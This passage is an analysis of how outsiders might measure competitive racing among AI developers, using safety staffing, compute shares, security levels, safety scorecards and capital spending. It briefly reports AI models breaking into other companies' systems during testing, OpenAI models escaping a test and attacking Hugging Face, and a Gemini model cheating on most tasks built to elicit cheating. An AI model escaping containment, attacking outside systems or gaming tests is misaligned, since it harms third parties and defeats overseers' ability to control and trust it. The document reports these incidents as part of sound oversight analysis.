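Outsiders can count staff without a company's help, since many researchers list their employer and job online. It is harder to decide which of them work on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16. If he is right, their share of the staff fell by more than half, because OpenAI was hiring quickly at the time. But this is one former employee's estimate, and it leaves out the people who worked on misuse of existing products. Some of those who left did so in frustration over the company's priorities, so the drop reflects both their opinion of OpenAI and its spending.

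Published papers are easier to check than job titles. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. A raw count favours companies that split their results into many short papers, and it misses unpublished safety work.

Safety's share of publications is a worse measure than the count, because competition also affects what companies publish. A developer that publishes 10 safety papers and 90 capability papers a year might start keeping 60 of the capability papers secret as rivals get closer. Safety's share of its publications would rise from 10 to 25 per cent, and an analyst relying on that share would conclude that the race had eased when it had intensified.

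### Who gives up the resources

A developer can give safety a larger share of its computing power by taking it from capability research or from customers, and only the first necessarily slows the developer down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two in a model of a single lab under a regulator. If the extra computing power comes from customers, the lab reaches every capability on the same date as before. If it comes from capability research, the lab reaches each capability later, which gives safety researchers more time to learn beforehand.

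A lab that uses 50 units for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for serving customers devotes about 9 per cent of its research units to safety. If it moves 20 units from customers to safety, that share rises to 33 per cent and the lab advances just as fast. If it takes the 20 units from capability research instead, the share rises to 45 per cent and the lab advances more slowly. An analyst who saw only the rise from 9 to 33 per cent might wrongly report that the lab had slowed down.

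In Gan's baseline case, taking the resources for safety work from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent if the lab does much of that work early. This is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research.

In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Because they came from product work, the main effect was probably to delay features for customers, and the move need not have slowed research on the next model. It followed a summer in which AI models had broken into other companies' systems during testing, so those incidents are a more obvious explanation than any change in competition. Without a breakdown, nobody can add the 150 to a count of safety staff, because reliability work mostly keeps the service running for paying customers and privacy work protects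 their data.

### The measures that Chan and colleagues propose

Chan and colleagues offer a more systematic approach. They propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is taking over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. The metrics are not meant to measure racing, but several would supply missing parts of the safety ratio. The table gives the paper's ratings of how feasible each is and how reluctant companies might be to share it.

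| Metric | What it records | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Share of working time spent on each activity | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers, by team | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Computing power | Amounts used for training, evaluation, experiments, internal use and customers | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of research spending | High | Moderate |
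| Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI speeds up their work | High | Low |

Software would record researchers' time by classifying what is on their screens, for example writing code, designing experiments or reviewing AI-generated work. Review time is the most relevant to how careful a company is being. If AI agents double their output while researchers cut their reviewing from ten hours a week to six, each piece of work gets 70 per cent less review time. This could mean that the company is in a hurry or that its agents have become more reliable. Chan and colleagues also warn that time is a poor guide to quality, and that the software would miss time researchers spend thinking about a problem on the way home.

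Safety's share of total spending can fall even if its shares of staff and computing spending stay the same, because it also depends on the capital share, the proportion of the budget that goes to computing. Suppose a company spends $500 million on researchers, 10 per cent of it for safety, and $500 million on computing, 6 per cent of it for safety. Safety's overall share is 8 per cent. If the computing bill rises to $4.5 billion and both percentages stay the same, the overall share falls to 6.4 per cent, because computing, where safety's share is lower, now makes up 90 per cent of the budget instead of half.

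Chan and colleagues also want to know whether AI helps safety researchers as much as it helps other researchers. Companies could compare AI's performance on safety and capability tasks, run experiments with and without AI assistance, or survey both groups. Suppose a tenth of researchers work on safety, and AI makes them 1.5 times as productive while tripling the output of the rest. Safety's share of the company's research output would fall from 10 to about 5 per cent, even though its share of staff stayed the same. This would matter a great deal for risk, but it would result from what AI does well and could happen in a company with no rivals. A measure of output would therefore be a less valid sign of racing than a measure of what managers chose to fund.

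Companies may be less willing to publish a metric the more useful it is. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of computing power as highly sensitive because rivals could learn from it how large a developer's resources are and how productively the developer uses them. They suggest that governments collect such figures confidentially and perhaps release totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect each company's secrets but hide the differences between companies, which an analyst most needs to see. If one developer cut safety's share of its computing power from 10 to 4 per cent after losing its lead, and an equally large rival raised its own from 4 to 10, their combined share would stay at 7 per cent.

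Somebody would also have to check the figures. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the company logs every job that runs on its chips, an independent auditor verifies how the company classified them, and the public report describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company counted as non-capability work. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all computing power, auditors could detect a large shift away from capability research but could not confirm a safety share as small as the 4 per cent in Dean and Larsen's example.

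### Security

Security should be assessed separately because a developer can be good at it and careless about everything else. The main asset to protect is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the American research institute RAND, contains the most widely used scale for rating how well a developer protects its model weights. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker the developer could probably stop.

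| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state, in a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Most capable states, in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

The security levels describe results, so they avoid some of the problems with measuring spending. A company may spend heavily on security and remain at SL2 because one contractor can still copy the weights. It may also fall to a lower level without cutting anything, if AI gives amateurs skills that only professionals had before. Spending would then have to rise every year to keep the same level, and the rise would not show whether rivalry had changed.

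The motive for security spending is harder to establish than the motive for safety research. Strong security protects the public from criminals or hostile governments that might misuse a stolen model, but it also protects the developer's lead. A rival six months behind could close the gap in a day by stealing the weights. A company in a hard race therefore has more reason to spend on security, and so does a government that wants to keep its companies' models from another state. But security also slows research, because staff wait for permissions, work on isolated machines and lose access to convenient tools. A company desperate to release first might accept weaker security to avoid these delays. So rivalry can raise or lower security spending, and an analyst who doesn't know which effect is stronger can't infer the intensity of the race from the total.

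Security spending can encourage caution even when a company's motives are selfish. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can take precautions because it is ahead of its rivals, and a company whose weights were stolen could lose that lead.

It would help to separate spending on defences against intruders from spending on containing the developer's own models. When OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, nobody had stolen anything. A company at RAND's security level 4 (SL4) could have had the same accident, because RAND's levels grade defences against theft. Stronger barriers around a model under test protect outsiders but do little to stop competitors from copying it. Spending more on such barriers while a rival was catching up would therefore be better evidence of care than hiring more guards for the model's weights.

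Security budgets don't show the time lost to delays. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's public filing disclosed that security concerns had delayed the training of a powerful new model. Time is what a racing company should be least willing to give up, so a delay of known length would be more informative than the security team's salaries. The motive could still be mixed, because a company that fears a rival will steal its next model also has a commercial reason to wait.

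## Outside scorecards of developers' safety practices

Developers disclose little about what they spend on safety, but they publish policies, safety documents and some test results. Several outside groups use this material to grade them. The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition, in July 2026, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. If the grades accurately measured how careful developers are, falling grades could indicate that a race was getting worse.

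### From an evidence sheet to a grade

One of the 37 indicators is whether a company runs human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a dangerous task, such as working out how to reconstruct a virus, with and without help from an AI model. The institute's staff first filled in an evidence sheet on each company's flagship model. They found no such trial for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but noted two for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. OpenAI had mentioned no randomised trial since GPT-5. Google had reported none for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although an outside laboratory had run one with novices who used several models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The entries for the other six companies read only "Not Mentioned".

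On 3 June 2026 the institute sent the sheets to seven independent experts, who each graded the domains they knew best. Reviewers gave each company a single letter grade for Risk Assessment, which covers uplift trials and five other indicators, and each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them to get the domain score. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for Risk Assessment.

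A single indicator has little influence on the final score. If every reviewer weighted the six indicators equally, a company that went from an F to an A on uplift trials would gain 0.67 points in the domain and 0.11 overall. The same improvement on one indicator would raise the overall score by 0.17 in the governance domain, which has four indicators, and by 0.07 in the information-sharing domain, which has ten.

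The evidence sheet is more useful than the grade for studying racing. For example, Anthropic ran uplift trials for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. These trials are slow, so a company in a hurry might skip them. Anthropic may also have seen little reason to repeat them, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already assessed. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute had praised Anthropic for running the only bio-risk trials with human participants. Anthropic's Risk Assessment grade fell from B in December 2025 to C+ in July 2026, but nobody outside the panel can tell whether the missing trials contributed.

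### Grades in four editions

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, in November 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic got a C, Meta failed and the other four got D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The July edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), covered seven companies, and the edition that December covered eight.

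| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
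| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

Letter grades and ranks exaggerate small differences. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 boundary, and the institute's report still lists it as a C+ in one place. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth to fourth. But Meta would have ranked fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai, the two companies just ahead of it in December, had both fallen below that.

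The institute has kept most of its indicators from one edition to the next. It used 33 in July 2025 and 35 in December, and for 2026 it added one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. Both additions are in the Current Harms domain, where Meta's grade fell from D+ to D-. One reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. If the panel counted that finding under the new incident indicator, part of the drop in Meta's grade came from a change in the index.

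The panel also stayed largely the same, with one new member in 2026, but even one replacement can affect the scores. If all seven reviewers graded every domain and a new member marked everything half a point lower than their predecessor, every company's score would fall by 0.07. None of the top three companies' scores changed by more than that between the last two editions.

Larger changes in score may also come from the grading. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then more than halved within a year, but its precautions probably didn't change that much. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence for companies that publish little. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers.

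xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is the largest change relative to its previous position among the American companies. It coincided with the first time since the original edition that xAI did not answer the institute's survey. Answering the survey is itself an indicator, and the answers also supply evidence for others. But reviewers had substantive complaints too, including reports that people had used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of minors. The published scores don't allow anyone to separate the effect of xAI's silence from that of its conduct.

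### Scorecards with fixed criteria

SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades only companies' safety frameworks, the policies in which a developer describes which dangers it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI scores 65 criteria from 0 per cent, for a practice the framework does not mention, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary one. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18.

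SaferAI's method sets the weights in advance, unlike the AI Safety Index. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), which uses SaferAI's criteria, Anthropic's decision-making scores were 25 per cent for naming who is responsible for each risk, 0 for a management risk committee, 75 for rules on whether to go ahead with a model and 75 for procedures after an incident. These count equally, giving an average of 44 per cent. Decision-making makes up a quarter of the governance score, which is itself a quarter of the total. A full score for its rules on going ahead would therefore raise Anthropic's total by about 0.4 percentage points.

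Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, extended the method to 12 companies. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. They scored each company on 65 criteria and published supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement with each of the 780 scores. Readers who disagree with a score can therefore find the sentence that led to it, which they can't do with the panel's letter grades.

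The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). IBM scored 95 in the latest edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

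The 2025 edition added new indicators and several new companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the average could have fallen without any company becoming more secretive. For example, if ten companies average 58 in both years and four newcomers average 14, the overall average drops from 58 to about 45. A fairer comparison would use only the companies and indicators that appear in both editions.

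AI Lab Watch, a website run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored seven companies by category until September 2025. Some of its categories are hard to judge from a policy document, such as whether a company has planned for dangerous capabilities that arrive soon. Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26 per cent for planning, Anthropic 14 and OpenAI 0.

### How far the ranking depends on the rater

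Two parts of the SaferAI-style score sheets show how the choice of weights can decide which company ranks first. One is governance, and the other, in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), covers how clearly a company defines the risk it will accept and the thresholds at which it must act.

| Company | Risk analysis | Risk governance | Equal weights | Analysis counts double |
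|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 48% | 37% | 33% |
| OpenAI | 34% | 38% | 36% | 35% |

Anthropic leads by a point when governance and analysis count equally, but OpenAI leads by two when analysis counts double. OpenAI moves ahead once analysis makes up more than about 56 per cent of the combined weight. Someone who thinks the main danger is a badly chosen threshold would favour counting analysis double. A measure of racing could reasonably give governance more weight, because Stelling and colleagues argue that independent oversight helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

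The scorecards agree more about the top companies than about the rest. In July 2025, the AI Safety Index and SaferAI both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. For third to fifth place, the index ranked Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, in that order, while SaferAI ranked Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. The two scorecards ordered eight of the ten possible pairs of these companies the same way.

AI Lab Watch differed from the index more clearly on particular subjects. For sharing information about risks, it gave xAI 28 per cent and Google DeepMind 13, while the index gave xAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a B for information sharing. AI Lab Watch ranked Google DeepMind first on planning, but the index placed it just behind Anthropic on Existential Safety, the closest equivalent category. The categories cover somewhat different things, so these differences are not purely disagreements between raters.

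Agreement between the scorecards is only partly independent evidence. The index takes its framework criteria from SaferAI, uses SaferAI's evidence, and has used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, so a mistake in the shared material could lower a company's grade on two scorecards.

Outsiders can't measure how much the index's reviewers agree, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. An average of 2.0 could come from four reviewers who each gave a company a C, which would be a fairly firm judgement, or from two who gave it an A and two who failed it, which would mean that the experts had no common view. The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming anyone.

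### Why a low grade is weak evidence of racing

A monopoly with little interest in safety would also get low grades, as would a careful company if nobody yet knew how to do what the graders wanted. In the latest index, no company got better than a D+ for Existential Safety, the category that covers how companies would control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Competition may have kept them from spending enough time on this problem, but it may also be too hard to have a good answer yet.

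Stelling and colleagues offer a way to narrow this down. They added up the highest score any company achieved on each criterion to get a "peer ceiling", the total for an imaginary company that matched the best of its peers on everything. The peer ceiling was 54 per cent, three times the median. Immature science does little to explain the gap of 36 percentage points between the two, because at least one company had already committed to each practice counted in the ceiling.

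The gap between the median and the ceiling was largest in governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the ceiling 75 per cent. In risk analysis, the figures were 17 and 39 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while risk analysis may need methods that are still being developed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), none of five companies scored above 3 per cent for its search for previously unknown risks. Such a low ceiling could mean that nobody knows how to do the work, or that no company wanted to go first. Any part of the gap that missing methods don't explain could still come from weak norms or cost rather than competition.

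Changes over time are better evidence, but the overall score can miss the changes that matter most. The 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic did so on 24 February 2026, mainly on the grounds that it could not control the risk alone because the danger depended on every frontier developer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Relaxing a safeguard and citing rivals as the reason comes close to the definition of racing.

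Yet Anthropic's overall score barely changed, from 2.67 to 2.66, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. But the panel judged the new framework the most detailed of all, which apparently outweighed the lost promise. An analyst who relied on the grade would have concluded that Anthropic had become slightly more careful.

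When the Future of Life Institute released the 2026 edition, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that the capabilities race had become more extreme, and he pointed to the abandoned commitments. The top three companies' scores had changed by at most 0.07 since December, so they do not show this. Russell may well be right, but the evidence for his view is in the documents the panel read.

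The index also appears too rarely to link a change to a rival's move. About seven months passed between the last two editions, and at the recent rate of one record-setting model every 52 days, that is enough time for four. A better test would score each version of a company's framework when it appears, using fixed criteria and raters who don't know which version came first. The analyst could then compare the dates of any weakening with the dates of rivals' releases. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened between versions, but companies often gave no clear reason, so it was hard to tell a retreat from a sensible revision.

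Laws may also change what companies write in their safety frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework. That could make companies take their promises more seriously, but it also gives them a reason to promise less or more vaguely. Framework scores could then fall across the whole industry without any change in competition.

### The case for grading, and the objections

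Scorecards are public and cover many companies at once, and the AI Safety Index has appeared every five to eight months since its first edition. They give outsiders a dated record of what companies promised, which is useful when a promise later disappears. Stelling and colleagues argue that one company's commitment makes it harder for others to claim the same step is impractical. The Future of Life Institute hopes to start a "race to the top" on safety, and its president, Max Tegmark, says the aim is not to shame anyone.

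If that works, the scores will become a worse measure of racing, an example of Goodhart's law. A company can raise its grade by publishing a document it previously kept private, or by filling in the survey, while competing as hard as before. One indicator is whether the company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Such a ban may be good policy, but a company could reject it and still test its models thoroughly.

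The most serious objection is that graders mostly see companies' written documents. xAI scored 57 per cent for setting a risk tolerance in 2025, against 7 per cent for Anthropic, because its framework quantified more of its limits. A year later the index's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Stelling and colleagues accept that written commitments may not match practice, but answer that legislation increasingly relies on frameworks, so their content matters.

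The institute also concedes much of this objection. It has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose it. But besides policies, the index includes scores on safety benchmarks and records of serious incidents, and the panel marked down companies whose treatment of whistleblowers did not match their written rules. The institute says it lets experts choose their own weightings to make use of their judgement, but admits that this makes grades less consistent.

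The survey fills some gaps, including how long outside evaluators had with a model, but companies choose whether to answer and how. Five of eight companies responded for the December 2025 edition, as Fortune (2025) reported, and five of nine responded for the next edition. Companies can also overstate what they have done. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute, Zhipu AI replied "yes" when asked whether it had commissioned independent testing before release, then explained that it intended to share its model with organisations it would not name. The 2026 survey asked for more detail on evaluators' financial and other ties to the company, which makes it easier to judge their independence but still relies on the company to answer truthfully.

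Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a research organisation, ranked four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The startup Gray Swan runs a tracker with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on 62.8 per cent of tasks designed to elicit cheating, compared with 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. But two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed.

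These results depend on engineering skill as well as care, and even a company without rivals would have reason to improve them, because customers want models that resist manipulation. But testers can repeat the same tests on every release. If a developer's safeguards were regularly weaker in models released soon after a rival's launch than in its other models, that would be much better evidence of racing than a low grade.

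## Capital spending and computing capacity

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, which in AI are mainly data centres and the chips inside them. It is the easiest indicator to observe because listed companies have to publish it every quarter. However, it measures effort and does not directly measure how careful developers are.

The biggest spenders are Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The Financial Times put their combined capital spending at about $410 billion for 2025, and after their first-quarter results the companies planned about $725 billion for 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Their plans for the whole year now total $720 billion to $740 billion.

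These totals depend on what an analyst includes. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report, gives $207 billion for the same quarter. Most of the gap arises because Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Meta has arranged for other investors to pay 80 per cent of the expected $41 billion cost of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas. It will then lease the data centres, so about $33 billion of construction may never appear in its capex.

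The choice of companies matters even more. Mint's *AI revenues are growing fast, but not fast enough* puts this year's infrastructure spending by America's biggest technology companies at $900 billion. SpaceX, whose AI arm develops the Grok models, is outside the group of four. Finance.ua reports that it planned to invest $88 billion this year, and $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site that size is hard to hide from satellites, but satellite images can't show what its chips are computing.

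### Spent, planned and promised

Auditors check companies' annual accounts but not their quarterly ones, so the figures for 2025 are more reliable than those for the third quarter of 2026. Spending plans are less reliable than either. Alphabet's *2025 Q2 Earnings Call* (2025) began with the usual warning that results could differ materially from executives' statements about the future. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late.

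Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so it records the expense as an operating cost, and the data centres appear in its suppliers' capital spending. It spent about $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (Observer, 2026). It spent more in the third quarter than the $8.95 billion it spent in the first half. Anthropic's 2026 accounts are unaudited (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

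| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capex, 2025 | About $410 billion | Spent, from audited years |
| Four companies' capex, third quarter of 2026 | About $210 billion | Spent, unaudited |
| Four companies' capex, all of 2026 | $720–740 billion | Partly a plan |
| Anthropic's computing costs, first nine months of 2026 | About $18.8 billion | Spent, unaudited |
| Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases | $900.9 billion | Promised, mostly over many years |
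| Anthropic's possible further payments | $150–175 billion | Conditional, with no fixed amount |

The total for Anthropic's commitments has risen with almost every account of its prospectus. A confidential draft in September put planned spending at $518 billion or more over a decade, and on 26 October MarketWatch calculated a total of as much as $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that the two figures rest on different bases. Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. The last figure is 74 per cent higher than the first, which dates from about six weeks earlier, but much of the increase comes from counting different things. Even the latest total leaves out the conditional payments in the last row of the table, which National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*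 describes as arrangements without fixed dollar commitments.

Contracts also differ in how firmly they bind. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the exit terms of each large deal. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon minimum sums whether or not it uses the capacity. Its deal with SpaceX's AI arm runs into 2029 and is worth up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. But from early 2027, either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice in spring 2027, it would owe about three more monthly payments, or about $9 billion.

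Adding Anthropic's commitments to the four companies' capital spending would count many of the same chips twice. Anthropic has promised Google about $121 billion for cloud services, and Google will buy equipment to provide them.

### Three explanations of the same curve

If growing demand explains the rise in capital spending, each company's spending should follow its own sales and orders. Companies should also be short of capacity, and a company that lost customers should cut back even if its rivals kept building.

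Falling costs could produce the same rise, even at a company with no rivals. When a given level of AI capability gets cheaper, customers may use so much more of it that total spending increases. If the cost of a task falls by 40 per cent, as Anthropic claims for its Opus 5.5 model compared with Opus 5, spending on such tasks rises only if customers run at least 67 per cent more of them. If this explanation is right, capex will rise after gains in efficiency, and the amount of computing will grow faster than the money spent on it.

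The third explanation, and the only one that involves a race, is fear of falling behind. If it is correct, companies will spend more than their own sales justify, accept poor returns, and increase their planned spending after a rival makes progress.

Sales are considerable evidence for the demand explanation. Google Cloud's revenue grew by 103 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. The table compares cloud growth with capex growth.

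| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Growth of capex | Growth of cloud revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | 39% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 114% | 103% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About 30% | 48% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | – |

Alphabet's spending and cloud sales grew at almost the same rate, and Microsoft's sales grew faster than its spending. Demand explains Amazon's spending less well. Some of its capital spending pays for warehouses, but spending on its cloud business alone rose by 102 per cent, more than twice as fast as that business's revenue. Meta has no comparable cloud sales, and it told investors that its Muse model would become profitable only once revenue had grown.

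A comparison within one quarter is unfair to Amazon, however, because companies build for customers they expect later. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects cloud revenue to grow by more than 40 per cent a year in both 2027 and 2028. This year's building will look like foresight if he is right and more like racing if he is wrong, although he might just have made a bad forecast.

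Falling costs, like rising demand, could explain higher spending on computing without competition from a rival. Anthropic spent 88 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025, and about 15 cents a year later. Its total computing bill nearly quadrupled over the same period. The cheaper service may have attracted the extra customers, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

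According to Anthropic's prospectus, customer demand consistently exceeds the company's available computing power, and in the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of capacity under short-term deals that cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. Yet Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of the computing bill in the first half of 2026, while at least 66 per cent went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic could have served more customers by moving some chips from research to customer use, so part of the shortage comes from its decision to spend heavily on the next model. That decision could reflect fear of rivals or an expectation that better models will sell.

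The companies' willingness to use up their cash is the strongest sign that they are spending for reasons besides current demand. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $36 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, but were about $45 billion short a year later. The four companies' market value fell by almost $900 billion after they reported results, but Amazon and Alphabet still told investors to expect substantially higher spending in 2027. Managers could act this way because they fear falling behind competitors or because they trust their forecasts more than the stock market does.

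### What executives have said about underinvesting

On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, a Barclays analyst asked whether AI computing might be overbuilt by the following year, Sherwood News reported. Alphabet's capital spending had just nearly doubled, to $13.2 billion for the quarter. According to Fierce Network, chief executive Sundar Pichai answered that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing".

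A monopoly could also say that sentence if customers were waiting and data centres took years to build, although people often quote it as evidence of a race. Pichai's next remark is better evidence because it is about being ahead of rivals, which a monopoly already is. The NZ Herald quotes him as saying that not investing "to be in the front" had a much more significant downside.

In October 2026, Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, gave a reason for investing early that did not depend on rivals: "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). An electricity company with no competitors has the same reason to build power stations before demand exceeds supply.

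In December 2025, Dario Amodei said that competition between companies, and with authoritarian adversaries, created "a lot of pressure to push things", as quoted in Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*. Two months later, he explained why Anthropic was holding back. He said that a company that bought computing power expecting revenue to grow tenfold a year would go bankrupt if it grew fivefold instead (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). For a young company with borrowed capacity, overinvesting can be a greater risk than underinvesting.

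Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $266 billion by the middle of 2026. Amodei may have set aside his caution out of fear, but Anthropic's revenue was also growing quickly enough to change a careful buyer's mind. Anthropic does express concern about competitors in its prospectus, which Mowshowitz reads as claiming that the company will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in having AI improve AI.

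Executives make these remarks to people whose money they need, and they tend to have several reasons for spending at once. CTech's *Google's AI strategy comes under fire as Pichai fights back* reported in July 2026 that investors worried Google was losing ground after it delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. By then, Alphabet's spending plan for the year was $20 billion higher than in January. But Pichai also announced that cloud revenue had grown by 82 per cent, according to the company's edited transcript of its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai 2026). The delay and the sales growth could each explain the higher plan.

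### Estimating a reaction from revised plans

Companies update their spending plans when they report results. An analyst could use these updates to estimate a reaction coefficient, k, much as economists did with military budgets. For each company and quarter, the equation would be

revision = constant + k × (rivals' revisions last quarter) + b × (surprise in the company's own demand) + error.

The demand term is needed because good sales can lead a company to raise its spending plan whatever its rivals do. One way to measure the surprise is to subtract analysts' forecast of cloud revenue from the actual figure. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Google Cloud brought in $30.7 billion against a forecast of $28.7 billion, a surprise of $2.0 billion.

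Fitzgerald's record of companies' spending plans for 2026 shows what can go wrong. The table uses the midpoint of each company's range, in billions of dollars, and leaves out the demand term for simplicity.

| Company | January | July | October | Rivals' revisions, January to July | Own revision, July to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | +67.5 | 0 |
| Alphabet | 180 | 200 | 200 | +67.5 | 0 |
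| Meta | 125 | 137.5 | 140 | +75 | +2.5 |
| Microsoft | 140 | 175 | 170 | +52.5 | −5 |

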